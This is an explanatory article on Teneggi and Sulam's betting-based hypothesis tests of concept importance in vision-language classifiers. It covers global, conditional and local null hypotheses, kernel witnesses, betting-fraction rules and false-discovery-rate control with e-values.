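# Teneggi and Sulam's betting tests of concept importance in vision-language models

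## What it means for a concept to matter to a prediction

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, then turns that list into a score for each class. Most methods for explaining such a classifier use a heat map to show which regions of the picture affected the score. Concept-based methods instead assign an importance to each of several properties that a person can name, such as "stripes" or "sky".

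Such importance scores are hard to interpret. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Jacopo Teneggi and Jeremias Sulam of Johns Hopkins University give the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether a model considered the size and the spiculation (the spiky outline) of a lung nodule when it rated the nodule's malignancy. A concept method returns one number for size and a smaller one for spiculation, but the radiologist can't tell whether the difference means anything or whether an irrelevant concept would have scored as high. Teneggi and Sulam treat importance as statistical dependence between the model's output and the concept, which a test can detect with a known risk of false alarm. Each of their tests is a sequence of bets, and they rank concepts by how few bets it takes to detect the dependence.

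### The classifier and its concept scores

Vision-language models such as CLIP map images and text into a shared space. An image encoder $f$ turns an image $X$ into an embedding $H = f(X)$, a list of 768 numbers in one common version of CLIP. A classifier $g$ then turns the embedding into a score $\hat{Y} = g(H)$ for one class, such as "dog".

In the experiments on photographs, $g$ needs no training of its own. The text encoder converts the phrase "A photo of a dog" into a vector $w$, and the score for "dog" is the inner product $\langle w, H\rangle$, which grows as the image's embedding points more nearly in the direction of the phrase. People call this a zero-shot classifier. Concepts enter by the same door: the text encoder converts "stripes" into a vector $c_j$, and the normalized inner product

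$$Z_j = \langle c_j, H\rangle \in [-1, 1]$$

is the concept score, the amount of "stripes" in the embedding. It measures the embedding and not the photograph. A high score means that $H$ leans towards the vector for "stripes", whether or not a person would see any.

The user chooses the list of concepts. Teneggi and Sulam use about 20, partly because people learn little from long explanations. They point out that a physician, a patient and a regulator may each want a different list for the same model.

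### Earlier measures of concept importance

Before text encoders could supply concept vectors, researchers had to learn them from examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations on pictures of striped things from its activations on random pictures. They used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the vector for "stripes". Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), computes the derivative of the zebra score along that direction for each zebra picture, then reports the share of pictures for which it is positive.

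TCAV has a significance test too. Kim and colleagues saw that even a random set of pictures yields a vector and therefore a score, so they retrained the vector against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if a t-test rejected an average score of 0.5. This removes concepts whose vector is noise. It doesn't settle the radiologist's question, because a derivative describes the response to a tiny change in each picture's activations, and the TCAV score counts only the sign of that response. The score doesn't measure whether the output and the concept vary together across real images.

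Concept bottleneck models build the concepts into the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to predict the concepts first and then the class from the concepts alone, which requires training images with concept labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) removed that requirement. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) keeps an existing encoder, projects its embeddings onto concept vectors, and fits a sparse linear model that predicts the label from the resulting concept scores. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation.

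The weights of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) explain its linear layer, however, and that may not be the model anyone plans to deploy. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original classifier was right 70% of the time and a PCBM with concepts from CLIP's text encoder was right 60% of the time, so the two may rely on different concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by adding a predictor that reads the full embedding, but that predictor's contribution isn't tied to any concept. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a newer PCBM that extracts concepts from the learned representation, uses multimodal language models to summarize and score them, and rebuilds each embedding from a sparse selection of them, but still makes its predictions with a linear layer.

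SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, uses sparse coding to approximate a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. The weights describe the image's embedding and are the same whichever classifier is applied to it. A large weight on "grass" is therefore no evidence that the score for "dog" depends on grass.

### Tests for pixels, words and genes

Meanwhile, hypothesis tests had also come into use for judging input features. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) replaced part of an input with plausible substitutes and tested whether the model's original output was unusual compared with its outputs on the altered inputs. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of two impalas a probability of 0.904 for the class "impala". Painting out the animal on the left lowered the probability only to 0.898,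 while painting out the one on the right lowered it to 0.307. Their test selected the animal on the right. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model in the neighbourhood of one input, selected only the animal on the left, and a viewer who saw just the two highlighted pictures could not have told which method was wrong.

Teneggi, Bharti, Sulam and colleagues (2022) asked the same kind of question about Shapley values in *SHAP-XRT*. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution to the output over all subsets of the other features. In their example, a clinician sees Shapley values of 0.30 for a patient's age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height, but has no rule for deciding which of these features to report. The SHAP-XRT test holds a chosen set of the patient's features at their observed values, draws the rest at random from their conditional distribution,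 and records the model's output. It then does the same with one more feature held fixed. If the distribution of outputs does not change, the extra feature is unimportant given the chosen set.

Teneggi and colleagues also proved that a feature's contribution to a given subset bounds the expected p-value of this test (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the feature were unimportant). The bounds are loose. For an output between 0 and 1, they guarantee an expected p-value below the 0.05 significance level only when the contribution exceeds 0.95. Most published Shapley values are far below that, so their size alone does little to establish whether a feature is important.

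The 2024 paper tests the original classifier, as the input-feature tests do, and lets the user choose the concepts, as TCAV does.

### Three null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the prediction does not depend on the concept. It rejects the null when the data would be too surprising if the null were true. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, which here means calling an unimportant concept important. The tester fixes a significance level $\alpha$ in advance, often 0.05, and a valid test makes this error with probability at most $\alpha$. Failing to reject the null does not show that the concept is unimportant, because there may be too little data to detect the dependence.

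"Does not depend on" can mean several things, and Teneggi and Sulam define three of them. Global importance concerns a whole population of images. Its null hypothesis for concept $j$ is

$$H^{\mathrm{G}}_{0,j}:\ \hat{Y} \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j,$$

where the symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ stands for independence. In words, someone who learns an image's score for concept $j$ knows no more than before about the classifier's output.

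This null takes no account of the other concepts, and concepts travel together. Take the class "dog". If dogs in photographs often come with sticks, the score for "stick" and the output for "dog" will tend to rise together, and "stick" is globally important. Yet a person who already has the scores for "tail" and "paws" may learn nothing more about the output from "stick". Statisticians call this conditional independence: $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$ if $B$ says nothing more about $A$ once $C$ is known, or $P_{A\mid B,C} = P_{A\mid C}$. The null for global conditional importance puts all the other concepts on the list, written $Z_{-j}$, in the place of $C$:

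$$H^{\mathrm{GC}}_{0,j}:\ \hat{Y} \perp\!\!\!\perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}.$$

Rejecting the conditional null means concluding that concept $j$ carries information about the output that the rest of the list doesn't. The result therefore depends on the other concepts listed as well as on concept $j$. If "tail" and "paws" are removed, "stick" may become important again. If the list includes two near-synonyms, such as "stripes" and "striped pattern", each may make the other redundant, so that neither counts as important even though the classifier plainly responds to stripes. A concept can also be important conditionally but not globally. For example, if an output is high exactly when two unrelated concepts are both present or both absent, each can be independent of the output when considered alone, but determine the output once the other is known.

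A PCBM is a special case of this scheme. If the output were a linear combination of concept scores, the conditional null for concept $j$ would hold exactly when the weight on $Z_j$ was zero. But a PCBM fits its weights to the true label $Y$, whereas the null above concerns the prediction $\hat{Y}$. If a classifier has learned a spurious link between sticks and dogs, that link appears in $\hat{Y}$ but may be absent from $Y$.

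A null hypothesis of conditional independence can be true for concept scores, because 20 scores do not determine an embedding of 768 numbers. With $Z_{-j}$ fixed, the output still varies from image to image, and $Z_j$ may or may not account for some of that variation. Burns and colleagues had objected that, for a neural network's inputs, a null of conditional independence given all the other inputs is always false. The output is a deterministic function of the inputs, so any change to one input changes the output at least slightly. They chose a different null for that reason.

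Both of these nulls are about populations, and a radiologist usually has one scan on the screen. For a single image with observed scores $z$, take any set $C$ of concepts and draw embeddings at random from among those whose scores on $C$ match the image's own, $\tilde{H}_C \sim P_{H\mid Z_C = z_C}$. Run the classifier on them to get $\hat{Y}_C = g(\tilde{H}_C)$, which is a distribution of outputs and not a single number. The null for local conditional importance, for concept $j$ and a set $S$ that does not contain it, is

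$$H^{\mathrm{LC}}_{0,j,S}:\ \hat{Y}_{S\cup\{j\}} \overset{d}{=} \hat{Y}_S,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Fixing concept $j$ at its observed score, on top of the concepts in $S$, leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. This is the SHAP-XRT null carried over from input features to concepts. It has no preferred direction: a concept is important if its observed score pushes the output up, and equally if it pushes the output down, so the absence of a concept from an image can matter as well. And it is many hypotheses in one. With 20 concepts there are 524,288 possible sets $S$ for each concept, and the answer can differ from one to the next.

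### Orthogonality is not independence

For a zero-shot classifier, the class is a vector $w$ and the concept is a vector $c_j$, so we can compute the angle between them without looking at any images. But a concept may still matter to the prediction even if the two vectors are orthogonal, so that $\langle w, c_j\rangle = 0$.

Lemma 1 of Teneggi and Sulam shows that, for a linear classifier and embeddings of at least three dimensions, neither orthogonality nor the global null implies the other.

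A model's output and a concept score can be dependent even when the vectors that define them are orthogonal. Suppose embeddings are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere, with $w$ as the first axis and $c_j$ as the second. The output is then the first coordinate, $H_1$, and the concept score is the second, $H_2$. Because the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, an output of 0.9 limits the concept score to between about −0.44 and 0.44, while an output of 0 allows anything from −1 to 1. The two are therefore dependent, although they are uncorrelated. In 768 dimensions this effect is tiny, since each coordinate is typically around 0.04 and barely restricts the others. But the embeddings of real photographs need not be spread evenly over a sphere, and their distribution, which the angle between $w$ and $c_j$ does not describe, determines whether the output and concept score are dependent.

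For the converse, let the vectors overlap, with $\langle w, c_j\rangle = \eta \neq 0$, and build embeddings whose concept score is $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ with equal probability. The overlap adds $\eta^2$ to the output when the score is positive and subtracts $\eta^2$ when it is negative. The part of the embedding orthogonal to $c_j$ can offset this difference, so the proof pairs embeddings that have opposite concept scores but the same output. The output then gives no information about the concept, even though $w$ and $c_j$ are not orthogonal. In two dimensions the orthogonal part can take only two values, which is too few to offset the difference in general, so the lemma requires three.

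The angle between two vectors cannot replace a test of how outputs and concept scores vary over actual images.

### Which null hypothesis?

Criticism of untested explanations has increased since 2024. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe trained on the network's representations of 300 film-review sentences predicted their sentiment better than chance, though the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The paper therefore treats explanations as statistical inferences, which need a stated uncertainty and an explicit null hypothesis.

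*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a randomized network as the null, so an explanation counts only if it is stronger for the trained network than for a copy with scrambled weights. This null is different from independence. In a scrambled encoder, $\hat{Y}$ and $Z_j$ would still be functions of one embedding, and as the sphere shows, they could well depend on each other. A test of the global null would then correctly reject, but the rejection would not be evidence about what the network had learned. Finding out whether training produced the dependence also requires the comparison with scrambled weights.

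In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) returned to gradients. They study models that answer in text when prompted with text and images, and they screen as many as 20,000 English words as candidate concepts. For each word, they average the derivative of the model's answer along the concept's direction and repeat the calculation on bootstrap resamples of the images (random redraws from the same set). They then use a t-test to check whether the result differs from zero, correcting for the number of words. On photographs of skin lesions, they found that "tattoo" and "purpura" raised the predicted chance of cancer. The images behind both words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When the researchers added such marks to pictures of plain skin, the predicted chance of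 malignancy rose in the conditions where they expected it to, based on their ranking.

That intervention is better evidence than the t-test. Resampling one set of images adds no new images, but each extra resample shrinks the standard error, so with enough resamples almost any nonzero average becomes significant. The stated significance level then no longer indicates the rate of false alarms, which Teneggi and Sulam set out to control.

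Janizek and colleagues argue that statistical dependence can mislead an auditor about which features a model uses. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from opacities in the lungs and ignores the marker that a hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. If an auditor tests it on images from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia happen to occur together, the output will depend statistically on the marker, and any audit that looks only at how outputs and concepts vary together will flag the marker. In Janizek and colleagues' synthetic version of this problem, with 60 fine-tuned models, a purely correlational method got the direction of the misleading feature's effect right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their gradient method. Rejecting the global null would be correct for the hospital's images but could wrongly suggest that the model uses the marker. Testing the global conditional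 null guards against this error if the auditor included "lung opacity" in the list of concepts and its score captures the opacities the model detects.

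## How a sequence of bets becomes a test

Teneggi and Sulam test all three null hypotheses with the same betting game. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and in each round bets part of it that the prediction depends on the concept. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the bettor can get rich only by luck, so a large fortune is evidence against the null.

The idea goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. Glenn Shafer revived it in *Testing by Betting* (2021), which compares a bettor's winnings with the p-value as a measure of evidence. That paper covers only simple problems, such as testing one fully known distribution against another. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) showed how to bet when neither distribution is known. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2022) extended the method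 to tests of independence, and *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) to tests of conditional independence.

### Wealth in a fair game

The bettor's wealth after round $t$ is

$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t \kappa_t).$$

The betting fraction $v_t$ is the share of current wealth at stake, and the payoff $\kappa_t$ is the gain or loss per unit staked. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the bettor can lose everything but never goes into debt.

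The game is fair if, under the null, the payoff averages zero given everything that happened before: $\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[\kappa_t \mid \text{past}] = 0$. The bettor chooses $v_t$ before round $t$, so both $v_t$ and $K_{t-1}$ are constants when we take the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[K_t \mid \text{past}] = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\mathbb{E}_{H_0}[\kappa_t \mid \text{past}]) = K_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If the expected wealth may also fall, but never rise, they call it a supermartingale. For any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, Ville's inequality gives

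$$\mathbb{P}_{H_0}(\exists t \geq 1 : K_t \geq 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha.$$

To see why, take $\alpha = 0.05$ and let the bettor quit on reaching 20. In a fair game, the expected wealth at quitting is at most 1. Since wealth is never negative, the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, because a higher probability would push the expected wealth above 1. The test therefore rejects the null the first time wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and that step is the rejection time. The bound covers all steps at once, so the tester may check the wealth after every round.

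### E-values and p-values

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The bettor's wealth is an e-value at any step, including one the tester chooses based on the wealth so far.

A p-value has a narrower guarantee. Under a true null, it falls below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, provided that the tester fixed the sample size in advance and computed the p-value only once. Someone who gets a p-value of 0.06 and collects more data to try again loses this guarantee. A tester who recomputes an ordinary z-test after every new observation will eventually see p fall below 0.05, even if the null is true. Testers can correct for the repeated looks, but Podkopaev and colleagues found that simple corrections leave a test with little power to detect real dependence.

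An e-value is also informative when the test fails to reject. Shaer and colleagues tested which HIV mutations are associated with resistance to a drug. Wealth reached 20 after 240 samples for one mutation that earlier studies had linked to resistance, but ended at 6.5 for another. That is too low to reject at the 0.05 level, but by Ville's inequality, the probability of wealth ever getting that high would be at most 15% if the mutation were unimportant.

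### An example with one concept

As a made-up example, suppose we test whether the output for "dog" depends on "tail" with $\alpha = 0.05$, so the test rejects when wealth reaches 20. The bettor always stakes half its wealth, $v = 0.5$, and every payoff is 0.5. Wealth then grows by a factor of $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ per step. It is 18.2 after 13 steps and 22.7 after 14, so the test rejects at step 14. If a concept with a weaker link to the output, such as "stick", has a payoff of 0.2 at every step, wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and the test rejects at step 32.

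Real payoffs fluctuate, which slows the growth of the bettor's wealth and delays rejection even when the average payoff stays the same. A payoff of 0.5 followed by one of −0.5 leaves the bettor with $1.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.94$ of the starting wealth. If the payoffs for "stick" alternated between 0.9 and −0.5, they would still average 0.2, but the test would reject at step 65 instead of step 32.

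### Building a fair payoff

A payoff must average zero when the null is true and should be positive on average when it is false. To get one, Teneggi and Sulam rewrite each null hypothesis as a claim that two distributions are the same. In each round the tester has a real sample $X$ and a comparison sample $\tilde X$ that would have the same distribution under the null. A function $\rho_t$ gives each of them a score, and the payoff is

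$$\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(X) - \rho_t(\tilde X)\big).$$

Under the null, exchanging $X$ and $\tilde X$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the difference, so the difference is symmetric around zero. The hyperbolic tangent maps the difference into the range from −1 to 1 and preserves this symmetry, so the payoff averages zero whatever $\rho_t$ is. A bad choice of $\rho_t$ makes the test slow, but it can't cause excess false alarms.

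A good choice scores real samples higher than comparison samples. The tests look for one using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|\rho\| \leq 1} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\rho(X)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\rho(\tilde X)].$$

The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in a given family. The function that achieves this difference is the witness. The limit on $\|\rho\|$ rules out functions that achieve a large difference merely by taking large values or by fluctuating rapidly to fit individual points.

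The family comes from a kernel, a formula $k(x, x')$ for the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a kernel, nobody has to carry out the search, because the witness has a simple form up to scale. Its value at a point is the point's average similarity to the real samples minus its average similarity to the comparison samples:

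$$\rho_t(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(X_i, x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(\tilde X_i, x).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a test based on it can detect any difference with enough data. A linear kernel lacks this property.

The samples in these sums must come from earlier rounds, so each round's samples enter the sums only after the bettor has settled that round. A point is maximally similar to itself, so including the current real sample in the first sum would raise that sample's own score. The payoff would then tend to be positive even under the null, making the game unfair.

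The scale of the payoffs also affects the test's speed. In one version of their test, Podkopaev and colleagues divide the difference by the spread of earlier differences before applying the hyperbolic tangent. Teneggi and Sulam's formula has no such step. When the dependence is weak, the witness is close to zero everywhere, and the payoffs may be so small that even the largest permitted bet earns little.

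### Comparison samples for the three tests

SKIT, the sequential kernelized independence test of Podkopaev and colleagues, tests global importance. Its null hypothesis is equivalent to outputs and concept scores being independent, as if they had been paired at random. Each step takes two images, with outputs and scores $(\hat Y_1, Z_1)$ and $(\hat Y_2, Z_2)$, and swaps the scores to get $(\hat Y_1, Z_2)$ and $(\hat Y_2, Z_1)$. To compute the payoff, the test sums the witness function over the real pairs, subtracts its sum over the swapped pairs, and takes the hyperbolic tangent of the difference. If one photograph shows a dog and the other a car, the swap combines a high output for "dog" with the car's low score for "tail". If such combinations are rare among real images, the witness will be lower for the swapped pairs and the bettor will gain. Because each step uses two images, a test that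 rejects at step 14 has used 28.

Podkopaev and colleagues tried SKIT on two coordinates of a random point on a sphere. In this case, a concept vector can be orthogonal to the class vector and still matter. SKIT detected the dependence in low dimensions, but its power fell as the dimension rose, even though each run could use up to 20,000 points.

To test global conditional importance, C-SKIT keeps the output and the other scores $Z_{-j}$ as they are and redraws only the score for concept $j$ from its conditional distribution, $\tilde Z_j \sim P_{Z_j \mid Z_{-j}}$. An image with high scores for "tail" and "paws" then gets a "stick" score that is plausible given those scores. Swapping doesn't work here because it would give the image the "stick" score of an unrelated picture, which would break the link between "stick" and the other concepts as well as any link between "stick" and the output.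 The redraw doesn't use the output, so $\tilde Z_j$ can't contain any information about $\hat Y$ beyond what the other scores provide. If the null is true, the same holds for the real $Z_j$, so the triples $(\hat Y, Z_j, Z_{-j})$ and $(\hat Y, \tilde Z_j, Z_{-j})$ have the same distribution.

This is the conditional randomization test that Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another, which statisticians call the model-X assumption, but it assumes nothing about how the output depends on them. The original version redraws the whole data set many times, often hundreds, and computes one p-value. Shaer and colleagues turned it into a sequential test, the e-CRT. They train a model to predict the output and bet that its error will be larger with the redrawn feature than with the real one. C-SKIT replaces the prediction error with the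 kernel witness.

On simulated data with 20 features, Shaer and colleagues found that the original test detected dependence more often than the e-CRT in small samples, and that the e-CRT matched it only beyond about 1,000 observations. But a sequential test can stop early on easy cases. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), which develops another sequential version, reports that early stopping lets its test use no more data on average than the original test, and sometimes less. Averaging the payoff over several redraws of the same feature raised the e-CRT's power by up to 20 percentage points. C-SKIT, as Teneggi and Sulam describe it, makes one redraw per image.

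X-SKIT tests local conditional importance, whose null already compares two distributions. In each round, it draws two embeddings. The first has the scores for concept $j$ and the concepts in $S$ fixed at the image's own values, and the second has only the scores for $S$ fixed. The classifier computes an output for each embedding, and the witness compares the two outputs. Suppose that fixing "tail" has so far produced outputs near 0.25, while leaving it free has produced outputs near 0.20. The witness is then positive around 0.25 and negative around 0.20. If the next outputs are 0.26 with "tail" fixed and 0.19 with it free, the bettor gains. X-SKIT needs no further images once it has a sampler, so the tester can keep running rounds for as long as they are willing to compute.

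### How much to bet

A bettor who knows the odds are favourable can still go broke by staking too much. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of a coin that pays +1 with probability 3/5 and −1 with probability 2/5, an average of 0.2 per round. Staking a fifth of current wealth every round makes wealth grow fastest, and it typically reaches 20 in about 150 rounds. Staking two fifths makes it shrink to zero with certainty in the long run, because the average of $\log(1 + v\kappa)$ is just below zero. Staking half, which worked well for a constant payoff of 0.2, ruins the bettor on this coin even faster, and staking everything reduces wealth to zero at the first loss.

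The best fraction to bet depends on the unknown distribution of the payoffs, so the bettor has to learn it using only past rounds. As Shaer and colleagues note, a bettor who saw the outcome first would stake everything before gains and nothing before losses, and would get rich even if the null were true. They split the initial capital across all fixed fractions from 0 to 1 and bet each portion at its own fraction in every round. The portions with good fractions grow and come to make up most of the total.

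Teneggi and Sulam use the online Newton step, which Cutkosky and Orabona (2018), in *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces*, proposed for betting on coins. After each round it moves the fraction in the direction that would have increased the logarithm of wealth in that round, taking smaller steps as information accumulates. It starts from $v_1 = 0$ and $a_0 = 1$, and for payoffs the update is

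$$z_t = \frac{\kappa_t}{1 + v_t\kappa_t}, \qquad a_t = a_{t-1} + z_t^2, \qquad v_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(v_t + \frac{2}{2 - \ln 3}\cdot\frac{z_t}{a_t}\right),$$

where "clip" cuts the result off at fixed limits. Cutkosky and Orabona use −1/2 and 1/2, so a single loss can never take more than half the bettor's wealth. With a constant payoff of 0.2, the fraction goes from 0 to 0.43 and then to the limit of 0.5, and the test rejects at step 33, one step later than with $v = 0.5$ from the start.

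Implementing the rule from the published formulas requires care. In the last expression, the appendix to Teneggi and Sulam's paper has $a_t$ where the current fraction $v_t$ belongs. This looks like a misprint, because $a_t$ is never below 1 and the printed rule would soon stake nearly everything in every round. Shekhar and Ramdas put the current fraction in the right place but keep the signs of Cutkosky and Orabona, who write the outcomes as losses. The version above changes both signs because its outcomes are payoffs. Teneggi and Sulam also clip at 0 and 1 instead of −1/2 and 1/2. These differences affect how fast wealth grows but not the false-alarm guarantee, which holds for any fraction chosen before the outcome.

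With the limits at ±1/2, there is a guarantee of growth. *Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2025) states it as

$$K_t \geq \exp\!\left(\frac{t}{8}\,\bar\kappa_t^{\,2} - \log t\right),$$

where $\bar\kappa_t$ is the average payoff so far. If that average stays away from zero, wealth eventually grows exponentially and the test is bound to reject. The bound is very cautious, though. For an average payoff of 0.2 it promises a wealth of 20 only after about 2,100 steps.

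The more recent *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) tunes the witness as well as the bet, by adjusting part of the kernel and the betting fraction together to maximize the wealth they would have earned on past data. It also estimates conditional means by regression, so it doesn't need to draw new samples of a variable from its conditional distribution.

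### Computing cost

At each step, a betting test evaluates the witness by comparing the new samples with all earlier ones. The work per step therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the total work grows with the square of the rejection time $\tau$. A fixed-sample kernel test also takes quadratic time in its sample size, but as Podkopaev and colleagues point out, it must repeat the calculation on hundreds of shuffled copies of the data to find its threshold. A betting test doesn't need these repetitions because its threshold is $1/\alpha$ from the start.

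C-SKIT also has to compare the scores of all $m$ concepts and run a sampler, which brings its computational complexity to the order of $T_n m \tau^2$, where $T_n$ is the complexity of sampling with $n$ data points. For X-SKIT it is $T_n \tau^2$. Sampling takes more computation in C-SKIT because every new image has different scores for the other concepts and so requires a new conditional distribution, while X-SKIT uses the same image throughout.

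### Could another bet grow faster?

The optimal e-value for a conditional null is the one whose logarithm has the highest expected value when the null is false. For the prediction and concept $j$, it is the probability density of the output given all the concept scores, divided by its density given all the scores except $Z_j$. C-SKIT doesn't estimate this ratio. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, October 2026) explains why that can be an advantage.

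They study antisymmetric bets like those of the e-CRT and C-SKIT, where exchanging the real and the redrawn value flips the sign of the payoff. Such bets use only part of what the model-X assumption provides, so in theory wealth grows more slowly than with the optimal e-value. However, the optimal e-value requires an unknown density. A tester has to pick a family of densities that may not contain the true one, then estimate the best member from limited data. Both steps slow the growth of wealth, and their combined effect can be larger than the loss from using an antisymmetric bet.

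Reyero-Lobo and colleagues quantified the comparison for weak signals. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in a predictor's average loss when a redrawn feature replaces the real one, and let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ be the variances of the loss with the real and the redrawn feature. One method approximates the optimal e-value by converting losses into densities. Its expected log growth per round is about $\Delta^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$, compared with about $\Delta^2/\big(2(\sigma_1^2 + \Delta^2)\big)$ for the antisymmetric bet. The antisymmetric bet therefore grows wealth faster when $\sigma_1^2 + \Delta^2 < \sigma_0^2$, which is plausible because a predictor's errors usually vary less when it has the real feature. The density-based method can be faster when signals are strong, because an antisymmetric bet can at most double the bettor's wealth in a round.

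They then returned to three of the HIV mutations that Shaer and colleagues had studied. For the mutation with a small effect, most of the antisymmetric bets rejected the null, but the density-based e-value did not. For the mutation with a large effect, all of them rejected it, though the density-based e-value grew most slowly. None rejected it for the mutation with no known effect.

Reyero-Lobo and colleagues also derived the best possible antisymmetric bet. Write $T$ and $\tilde T$ for the scores of the real and the redrawn sample, and $f$ for their joint density when the null is false. The best payoff, with all wealth at stake, is

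$$\frac{f(T,\tilde T) - f(\tilde T,T)}{f(T,\tilde T) + f(\tilde T,T)} = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{f(T,\tilde T)}{f(\tilde T,T)}\right).$$

The right-hand side follows from a standard identity and, like the payoff in C-SKIT, is a hyperbolic tangent. C-SKIT takes the tangent of the difference between two witness values, while the best bet takes it of half the logarithm of a density ratio. That ratio involves only two numbers per round, so a tester could estimate it from past rounds and might reject the same null sooner.

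## Which guarantees hold for the list of important concepts

A user who tests 20 concepts one by one at the 0.05 level may get one false alarm on average even if the output depends on none of them. Controlling the error of each test is therefore not enough to make the whole list trustworthy. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejections:

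$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\tilde S \cap S_0|}{\max(|\tilde S|, 1)}\right].$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the set of concepts that the procedure accepts as important by rejecting their null hypotheses, and $S_0$ is the set of concepts whose null hypotheses are true. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when $\tilde S$ is empty.

### A threshold that falls as the list grows

The procedure rests on a theorem that Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas proved in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020). They call a procedure self-consistent if every accepted hypothesis has an e-value $e_j$ of at least $m/(\alpha|\tilde S|)$, where $m$ is the number of hypotheses tested. Rearranged, this is $1/|\tilde S| \leq \alpha e_j/m$. Each false discovery adds $1/|\tilde S|$ to the share of errors, and an e-value averages at most 1 under a true null, so

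$$\mathrm{FDR} \leq \sum_{j \in S_0} \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[e_j]}{m} \leq \alpha\,\frac{|S_0|}{m} \leq \alpha.$$

The proof holds however the e-values depend on one another. This matters because scores for "tail" and "paws" rise together and every test uses the same output. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual method for p-values, has a weaker guarantee because its FDR bound grows by a factor of about $\log m$ under arbitrary dependence, according to *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021).

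Teneggi and Sulam build the list greedily. To become the $s$-th concept on the list, a concept must reach a wealth of $m/(\alpha s)$. With $m = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the thresholds are 400, 200, 133, 100 and so on down to 20 for the twentieth concept. At each stage, the procedure adds the remaining concept that reached the current threshold earliest, and it stops when no remaining concept has reached it.

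In the earlier example, wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 per step for "tail" and 1.1 for "stick". If the other 18 concepts earn nothing, "tail" reaches 400 at step 27 and enters the list first. "Stick" then needs only 200, which it reaches at step 56. With a threshold of 20, their tests would have rejected at steps 14 and 32, so correcting for 20 concepts roughly doubles the wait.

Teneggi and Sulam sort the accepted concepts by these adjusted times, which can misorder two concepts whose wealth grows at similar rates. For example, if "stick" were replaced with "paws", whose wealth grows by a factor of 1.23 per step, "paws" would be accepted second. Its wealth would pass 200 at step 26, one step before the wealth of "tail" passed 400, so sorting by time would place "paws" first even though its wealth grew more slowly throughout. Comparing all concepts at one common threshold avoids this.

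The greedy procedure can also miss concepts that the theorem would allow. Suppose two concepts end with a wealth of 250 and the others have nothing. Neither reached 400, so the greedy procedure accepts neither. The standard rule, e-BH, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$ and accepts the top $k$ concepts. For $k = 2$ the threshold is 200, so e-BH accepts both. If all 20 concepts ended at 390, the greedy procedure would still accept none, while e-BH would accept all 20.

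By construction, e-BH returns the largest self-consistent set. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that a smaller set can be useful if the discoveries must also satisfy a structural or logical constraint. Teneggi and Sulam impose no such constraint, so it is hard to see what the greedy rule gains by making fewer discoveries.
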